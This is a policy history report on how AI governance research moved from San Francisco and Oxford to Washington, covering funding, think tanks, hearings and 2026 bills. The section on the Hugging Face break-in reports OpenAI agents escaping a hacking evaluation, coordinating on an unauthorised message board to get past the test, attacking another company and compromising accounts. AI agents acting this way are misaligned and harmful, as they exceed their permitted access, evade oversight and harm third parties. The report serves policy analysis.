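# How and why AI policy research moved from San Francisco to Washington

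## AI policy research before it reached Washington

AI governance means the rules, institutions and decisions, public and private, that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes laws, companies' decisions to withhold models, and researchers' habits about what they publish. Around 2016, the few people who studied the governance of advanced AI worked mostly in San Francisco, at companies and foundations, and at the University of Oxford. Ten years later, much of that work happens in Washington, in think tanks, congressional offices, federal agencies and the policy offices of AI companies.

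The broad definition goes back to the early researchers. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led the Oxford group, defined governance in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) as all the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms and institutions as well as policies and laws. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) assigned the technical questions of how to build AI to the neighbouring field of AI safety, while governance covered the institutions and settings in which people build and use it.

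People try to influence these decisions through policy research, advocacy and lobbying. Policy research is analysis for those who have to decide, such as an economist's estimate of what a licensing rule for AI models would cost. Advocacy is arguing for one outcome, as a group does when it campaigns for the rule. Lobbying is paid contact with officials on a client's behalf, as when a company pays a firm to talk senators out of the rule. But *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that advocacy groups also lobby and that some policy nonprofits fit no label neatly.

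### A small circle in San Francisco and Oxford

OpenAI's founders started the company in San Francisco around 2015 and 2016 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most or all of the tasks a human can. Helen Toner, who was starting to work on AI policy in the same city, recalled in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that this looked odd because even machine-learning researchers did not discuss AGI in polite company, and DeepMind was the only other serious lab that talked about it. Toner still felt late, because the deep-learning boom was already well under way. She described the set of people with informed views on the subject as "really small".

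Her employer was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It also paid for much of the work in Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute, home of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had been studying very advanced AI for years. The institute's governance researchers formed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) under Dafoe. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a 2018 interview, Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen of us". GovAI's annual report for that year lists five full-time core researchers plus affiliates, which probably explains the difference. It also records £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy to the institute as a whole and $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

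OpenAI's first policy staff included Jack Clark, the policy director, and the researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage. Clark spent about half his time explaining the technology to officials and others. Brundage had moved in the opposite direction from most people in this report. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, that he had worked on energy policy in Washington and drifted into AI policy because so few people were doing it. That work took him to Oxford and, by early 2019, to OpenAI. In 2017 he could not name a good introduction to the field, but he suggested a reading list by Dafoe and mentioned that some of the thinking existed only in Google Docs shared among colleagues.

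### What they wrote, and for whom

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, was the circle's best-known early publication. It came out in February 2018, a year after a workshop in Oxford, and examined what criminals, terrorists and repressive states might do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its central concern was that AI would make attacks cheaper. Some attacks need skilled human labour, which limits how many people can carry them out and against how many targets. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular victim, and so has to choose between writing a few convincing messages and many crude ones. With software that writes the messages, the fraudster can send many convincing ones. The report also examined similar cases involving drones, surveillance and forged video.

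The paper's 26 authors were fairly representative of the field at the time. Seven listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, four came from a sister centre in Cambridge, three from OpenAI, and Toner from Open Philanthropy. Washington had little representation, though two authors worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank there.

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. In one, they asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, but they didn't propose any particular law. In the others, they asked AI researchers to take the harmful uses of their own work seriously and warn those affected, and asked the field to borrow practices from computer security and bring more kinds of experts into the discussion. They listed legislation and regulation later, among the topics for future study.

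Toner later had doubts about the framing. She told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, that the organisers had hoped for a report that had obvious villains and that readers anywhere in the world could support. By 2019 that was much harder, because the Chinese government was using AI to surveil Muslims in Xinjiang, which many Western observers found plainly unethical.

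Dafoe's research agenda followed in August 2018. He divided the field into three parts: the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it is improving); the politics among firms, governments and publics; and "ideal governance" (the arrangements people would choose if they could). He concentrated on four extreme risks: dictatorships that AI makes almost impossible to dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims conflict with human values, and a slower loss of what people care about as competition forces them to trade it away.

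To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe imagined a leading AI lab one year in the future. The lab realises that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or intelligence analysis. Dafoe asked what the lab should do and what outsiders should advise. His list of those who would need advice puts AI labs first, followed by governments, nongovernmental organisations and the public. The order may be accidental, but in the scenario a company has to make the first decision.

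Dafoe also said openly that he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme stakes first. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and he had made the case for such research at one of its conferences in Boston in 2017. GovAI did have contact with officials, but much of what it listed for 2018 was outside the United States. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of a European Parliament subcommittee, and Bostrom attended a summit convened by the French president. Bostrom also went to an "AGI Weekend" hosted by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The clearest link to Washington was Jeffrey Ding, whose report on China's AI plans led to an invitation to lecture to the capital's policy circles at Georgetown University. That the invitation came from work on China rather than extreme risk may reflect what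 interested Washington at the time.

### Why companies looked like the place to act

Brundage explained the reasoning to Wiblin in 2017. Computing power and talent were concentrated in a few organisations, and he saw almost no chance that an outsider would overtake them. He thought that if those few agreed to be careful in the last stages of development and to check one another's safety procedures, that would address most of the danger. He suggested enforcing the agreement by requiring developers to accept safety monitoring in return for access to the latest breakthroughs or the best computing power, though he said the idea was unfinished.

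He thought governments needed AI experts on their own staff, and soon. But he feared that if governments led the long-term effort, they would treat AI as a matter of national security and speed up the race that safety researchers wanted to avoid. The field also had almost nothing to offer legislators, a practical obstacle that seems at least as important in hindsight. Its researchers had agreed on broad principles, above all that arms races were bad, but Brundage conceded that none of this was yet "super actionable".

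On 14 February 2019, OpenAI gave an example of what a company could do alone when it announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It had learned by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI explained in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it released only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model. Clark and Brundage were among the announcement's seven authors, and Dafoe was one of the outsiders who commented on a draft.

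Labs had withheld results before. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview recorded on the day of the announcement, Brundage argued that OpenAI's decision was new because the company publicly gave misuse as its reason, hoping other labs would adopt the practice. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawnmower manufacturer that opens its publicity by saying the mower leaks a little oil.

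OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The pauses gave outsiders time to study each size. In August, OpenAI reported an experiment by Cornell University researchers in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. By then the company had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size model, and some had openly adopted a similar staged approach. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

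Many academics thought OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was for show. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that researchers in language processing had reacted largely with hostility, some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted headlines. The argument was still going in 2025, when OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution. Brundage, who had left the company, objected that the gradual release was an early form of the method OpenAI now recommends, as Nolan recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). The lack of misuse does not settle the matter, because it could mean either that the danger was small or that the gradual release worked.

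The procedure matters more than the dispute in showing who held the power, because one company chose the risk, the timetable and the outside researchers who got early access. OpenAI wanted governments only to monitor AI's spread and effects better and to measure its progress better. The arrangement was weak because OpenAI's restraint could gain time only while every other group able to build the model also held back. Congress and a Washington think tank discussed the decision after the San Francisco company had already made it. OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) discussed the release that October.

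### Who makes AI policy in Washington

Congress writes the laws and sets a federal budget of roughly $6 trillion a year. Bills rarely pass on their own, so most changes are added to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. The White House, with a staff of about 2,000, sets priorities for the rest of the executive branch and can act quickly by executive order, though an order cannot override a law. Federal agencies write and enforce the detailed rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, which ban or require a licence for foreign sales of goods such as advanced chips. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies for deceptive claims about AI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. Think tanks have no formal power, but they supply analysis that officials lack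 the time to do themselves. As 80,000 Hours points out, they also supply staff when a new administration has thousands of posts to fill.

### Helen Toner's route

Toner worked in most of the places described so far. She began working full time on AI policy in San Francisco in 2016, and at Open Philanthropy she advised policymakers and grantmakers. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Dafoe's group in Oxford. In 2019 she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and became its director of strategy. CSET's main backer was Open Philanthropy, her former employer, which gave it $55 million to start.

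That June she testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had created to watch for risks in American dealings with China. She mainly argued that a country can't keep AI within its borders, because researchers share most of their advances freely online. She suggested to Wiblin and Harris that they test any sentence about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether it still makes sense. The commissioners had sent their questions ahead of time, and these matched CSET's unfinished reports so well that she took many of her answers from the drafts. Few GovAI papers from the previous year would have helped her answer those questions.

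When OpenAI appointed Toner to its board in September 2021, it cited her knowledge of AI policy and global AI strategy (OpenAI, 2021). Toner added in her interview on The Cognitive Revolution that she knew China and national security and had taken the idea of AGI seriously for years, which was a rare combination then. Four months earlier, OpenAI had appointed Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, explaining that its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. OpenAI had once developed its policy thinking with friends in Oxford, but it was now recruiting directors with experience of Washington.

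Toner left the board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 but stayed at CSET. She was its interim head in September 2025, and CSET now lists her as executive director. She testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

### Timeline

- 2015–2016: OpenAI starts work in San Francisco.
- February 2018: Brundage and colleagues publish *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.
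- August 2018: Dafoe publishes his research agenda.
- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model.
- 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown University.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Late 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who soon returns.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI.
- December 2025: President Trump issues an executive order against state AI laws.
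- 9 September 2026: Paul Christiano, a former CAISI adviser, joins OpenAI's board, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: President Trump meets AI executives at the White House, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.
- 5 October 2026: News breaks that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is taking over the White House's AI portfolio, in a report by DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

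## Why government became the place to work on AI policy

In 2017 Brundage expected a handful of companies to make the decisions that mattered, and he worried about what would happen if governments took the lead. Within a decade, much of his field was working on government policy or inside government. Five factors help explain this change. The evidence is strong for competition with China and the release of ChatGPT, fairly good for the incidents of 2026, and weak for the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive. The fifth factor, the government's legal powers, differs from the others because it existed all along.

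### Powers that companies lack

OpenAI could withhold GPT-2, but it could not stop another group from building and releasing the same model. The agreement among labs that Brundage had in mind could not bind a firm that refused to sign. A government can forbid chip sales abroad, make a company answer questions, or keep a product off the market, even when companies would rather not cooperate.

80,000 Hours separates these formal powers from informal ones, such as coordinating agencies, setting an agenda or making a good argument. Researchers have only informal power, so the guide advises them to look for places that control money or rules directly, or that can reliably influence those that do. It also suggests that the US government may be the most important actor in how AI develops.

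Some of these powers don't require a new law. In an interview with Axios, *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, Toner pointed out that Congress can invite executives to testify about what they are building, how they test it and which risks they measure. She thought many people in a divided field could at least agree that they wanted to see more of what happens inside the leading companies.

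All of this was also true in 2016, when few people acted on it, so the government's powers can't explain the timing. The change came when Congress began to apply those powers to AI. The annual defence law, signed in August 2018, the same month Dafoe published his research agenda, required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need export controls. That November the department listed AI among the candidates. Somebody had to work out what a control should cover, and computer chips became one of CSET's first subjects when it opened in 2019, as Toner told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview. The careers guide is good evidence of why people choose Washington now, but it is much more recent than CSET, so it isn't evidence of why the first people came.

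### Competition with China

The same defence law created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, but nobody from OpenAI or Dafoe's group in Oxford. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was also a member, and had earlier run the intelligence agencies' research arm.

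In March 2021 the commission published its final report of more than 750 pages, warning that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI. The commission urged Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also recommended that the government work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

Much of the commission's influence came from good timing. Before its final report, it sent Congress batches of recommendations, some already drafted as legislation, so that members could add them to the annual defence bills. In the defence law for 2021, Congress put the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the deputy secretary of defense, as the commission had asked. The law also authorised subsidies for chip factories, which Congress funded in 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act. Both the commission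 and the chip industry had argued for the subsidies, so it is hard to divide the credit. Congress did not create the academy that the commission wanted for training government technologists.

After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt paid for a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to carry on its work. CSET was growing at the same time. Toner told 80,000 Hours that in 2019 a centre for national security and emerging technology was still "kind of a novel idea". CSET hired data scientists and built a team to translate Chinese documents. In one recent project, its researchers went through almost 3,000 tenders from the Chinese military to find out which organisations supply it with AI.

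Toner also gave a reason why raising China got policymakers' attention when other subjects did not. For several years, hostility to China was one of the few things people in American policy could agree on, so a measure that would hurt China could win support before its backers had agreed on its purpose.

There is good evidence that rivalry with China helped make government the place to work on AI policy. Congress wrote the rivalry into a statute four years before ChatGPT and funded a staff. The early careers of Ding and Toner also fit this explanation, since Washington audiences asked them about China. But the rivalry has also worked against regulation. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Brundage had feared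 this kind of race in 2017.

### ChatGPT and the hearings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Members of Congress had heard about earlier models in testimony, but they could try this one themselves. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading text that ChatGPT had written. Altman asked for a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had wanted governments to do little more than monitor and measure AI. In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both warned of extreme risks.

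Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and more than 60 senators attended the first. A forum in December was about "doomsday scenarios". Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022.

All this activity produced little law. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap instead of a bill, and took its main spending figure, $32 billion a year, from the National Security Commission on AI. President Biden had already issued an executive order on 30 October 2023. It used a law from the Korean War to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration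 announced two days after issuing the order, continued under the name CAISI and gave technical specialists a place to test models inside government.

ChatGPT clearly helped cause the surge in 2023. The number of bills doubled within a year, and senators spent much of that year questioning the people who made ChatGPT. But there were already 88 bills in 2022, so interest had been rising before most legislators had heard of chatbots. ChatGPT probably did as much to bring the companies to Washington as to bring independent researchers.

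### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, removed Altman as chief executive, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Unusually, the board of a nonprofit controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. The firing was therefore a serious test of whether an AI company could govern itself. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had his job back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

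In 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested to Toner that the tech industry had judged the decision harshly, while people in Washington policy circles had been much more sympathetic. Toner said this was "definitely true" and offered some reasons, though she was speculating a little. She said Silicon Valley has a cult of the founder, in which the board's job is to cheer on the chief executive. People in Washington don't share that view of founders and are less inclined to assume that companies do the right thing. They also have different expectations about how much anyone will reveal about a sensitive matter.

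Toner thought her own position mattered most because she was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, so people in Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation everywhere. She believed this had helped make the board's decision possible and had let her speak about it afterwards more freely than the other directors. In Washington she still meets people who know CSET's work but not her name, while on the West Coast she is more likely to meet people who know her only from the board.

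This is a plausible account of how the two cities differ, but it comes from someone who was at the centre of the dispute, and it gives no example of a researcher who left for Washington because of the dispute. The timing also counts against it, since the Senate hearings, most of Schumer's forums, Biden's order and the announcement of the AI Safety Institute all came before the board acted. Legislators who distrust self-regulation may not have OpenAI's board in mind, either. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media and foreign interference online as the failures that Congress should not repeat. The crisis probably confirmed a distrust of self-regulation that was already common in Washington.

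### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that the models being tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and an advanced internal prototype. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

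Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR then found that roughly 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, apparently to work out how to get past the hacking test. The agents had also compromised accounts on other platforms, which OpenAI disclosed on 28 July, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

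The aftermath showed how little information the government could demand. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor conducted the outside investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. The think tank IAPS argues in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York were unlikely to force answers from the company, because the break-in probably fell below their reporting thresholds and even a reportable incident requires little more than a summary. IAPS therefore drew up questions for Congress to ask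 OpenAI, such as whether the company had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did.

Within days, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In November Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, justified a broader bill by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of tests and hacked other firms, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,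 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Statements like these are direct evidence that the incident increased an existing demand for public authority. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a draft law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as joining "the growing ranks" of such frameworks on Capitol Hill.

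Not everyone in Washington drew the same lesson. Roll Call reported that in September, after AI companies had issued new warnings about their own technology, Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord with AI executives at the White House. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

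Even so, the administration soon took on more of the work itself. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned companies not to report incidents late, and that one of them was to build a system for reporting breaches and hacks. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but by early December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.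 Although the administration said it preferred not to regulate, it had created a good deal of work for people who know how to test models.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has considered many AI bills but has not passed a general law on frontier models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Since then the proposals have become tougher. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, single out three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

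| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What else the government could do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse a licence, which a developer would need before releasing an advanced model | Not law; announced 3 December |
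| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow | Not law; discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked a provision that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change may have lost Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

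The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model goes on sale or into public use. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A later president could drop an informal practice much more easily than a statute.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from unintended actions by their models, which seems to describe what happened to Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would improve their successors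 without people in charge. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the act would take 18 months to take effect.

All three bills will also lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump can still veto what they pass. 80,000 Hours uses the term "policy window" for the period after a shock when an idea can suddenly become law, and nearly five months have passed since the break-in. Congress passed meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared in 1906, but it took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer.

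### Did researchers follow the money or the lobbyists?

A sceptic could say that researchers went to Washington because their funders paid them to, and the dates partly support this. Open Philanthropy, where Toner had once worked, funded the launch of CSET in 2019, well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject in Congress. Without that grant, fewer researchers could have afforded to spend those years on AI policy in the capital.

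Open Philanthropy's money can't by itself explain why Washington grew so much, because it was also paying for research in Oxford. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI with public funds before CSET opened, and senators didn't need a foundation grant to hold hearings in 2023. Most likely, funders saw the government's interest early and made it possible for researchers to respond. Their influence was large, because they affected who arrived first and what those people studied, but officials would have wanted advice on AI anyway.

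The other rival explanation, that researchers followed the companies because their lobbying had brought the debate to Washington, does not fit the early years. OpenAI reported no federal lobbying until 2023, when CSET was already four years old. But older technology companies had been in Washington much longer, and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had already helped set the agenda as members of the commission that advised Congress on how to compete with China.

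The explanation fits the period since 2023 better. By 2025 AI companies were hiring more policy staff in Washington than ever. Toner told Axios that this had a benefit, because the companies understand the technology and can tell whether a proposal is realistic. She added that their incentives differ from the public's, and that their policy teams often seem to say something different from what their own researchers say. Both problems are reasons for independent researchers to be in Washington too. In 2026 the companies' warnings also helped put regulation on the agenda, and Schiff wrote that the biggest companies were "clamoring" for it.

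Lawmakers have not simply accepted what the companies offered, though. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Within seven weeks of the leak, members of Congress had put forward the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act, both stricter than anything before.

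## How philanthropy paid for AI think tanks in Washington

Much of the early money for independent AI policy research in Washington came from Open Philanthropy in San Francisco. The foundation would choose a subject, find someone it trusted to lead an organisation, and promise several years of funding. The new think tank could then hire analysts, who published reports and took them to officials. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said that besides publishing papers online, CSET's staff find the officials who handle a subject, brief them, and work with their teams on legislation.

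### The grant that launched CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the funder expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and thought the results would depend on details that nobody could foresee yet. So Open Philanthropy paid for people who could advise on whatever policies came up, without backing any one policy.

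The foundation also had a more specific worry, that national security officials care too much about technological superiority. It took this from *Technology Roulette*, a report for CNAS by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, who argued that a country can have the best technology and still suffer accidents, or end up in an arms race in which each side is tempted to strike first. Open Philanthropy hoped that better-advised officials would take those dangers more seriously.

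Open Philanthropy made the grant in large part because of Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. It asked defence and intelligence leaders about his reputation before committing the money. It also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the cost. Of the seven colleagues the foundation named, only Toner came from the circle in San Francisco and Oxford. Five of the others, including a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, had worked in or for the federal government.

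Matheny told Georgetown University that on AI the "demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". As director of a new think tank, he had an interest in saying so, but he was probably right, since Congress had set up the National Security Commission on AI only months before. Georgetown was chosen to host the centre ahead of several other leading universities, partly because of its place in the capital's policy community.

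Open Philanthropy acknowledged several risks. It might be too early to give officials useful advice about advanced AI. By drawing attention to the subject, CSET might bring on regulation too soon, which the foundation thought could do harm. And if Matheny left, the foundation would have to reconsider its support.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.9 million over three years. Together with the first grant, this brought the total to about $102 million. CSET described the total as more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, or nearly $15 million a year. Its new director, Dewey Murdick, said the arrangement let researchers choose the most important topics instead of working towards short-term project deadlines.

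By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. In 2026, CSET's *Our Team* lists 49 staff and seven non-resident or affiliated researchers. So CSET grew quickly for two years and then stayed about the same size, even though Washington became much more interested in AI after 2022.

Money may be part of the reason. Few other funders give on Open Philanthropy's scale. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, for example, records a one-year grant to CSET of $275,000 in October 2024. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) thanked two donors of $1 million or more, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is not on the list under either name, although CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999. Nvidia, which sells the chips whose export CSET's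 researchers study, gave less than $15,000.

### Why the foundation preferred research to particular laws

Shortly after the 2020 election, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, explained the strategy in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He began with a success from 1991. The Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for research on what might happen to them. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers, who included the future defense secretary Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then drafted a bill with Carter and others to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

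The research probably improved the plan and helped it pass, but this example doesn't show that the foundations' money caused the law. Carter later recalled that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them.

AI was a harder problem for Muehlhauser because he often could not tell whether a policy would help or do damage, which he called "sign uncertainty". Strict rules in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or they might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

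A calculation shows why the risk of harm matters to a funder. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its chance of doing nothing drops to 30%. The chance of success is still 40%, but the expected benefit falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each.

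This reasoning led Open Philanthropy to fund research on which goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might become influential, and general advice to governments. It also funded some advocacy, but only for goals it had become fairly confident about. The grants that weren't for advocacy were still a way of gaining influence. The foundation gave the Wilson Center, a Washington policy forum, $400,000 for seminars on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, it hoped these would help "identify and empower influential experts". Such grants can affect whom Congress listens to on a bill even if the funder takes no position on it.

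### More think tanks after ChatGPT

Several new AI policy groups opened in Washington within about a year of ChatGPT's release. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) traced most of them to effective altruism through their funding or their founders. Eric Gastfriend, who initially funded Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, had co-founded Harvard's effective altruism student group. Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had once helped run a project to start such groups at every college, though by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement.

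| Organisation | Start | Documented funding | Approach |
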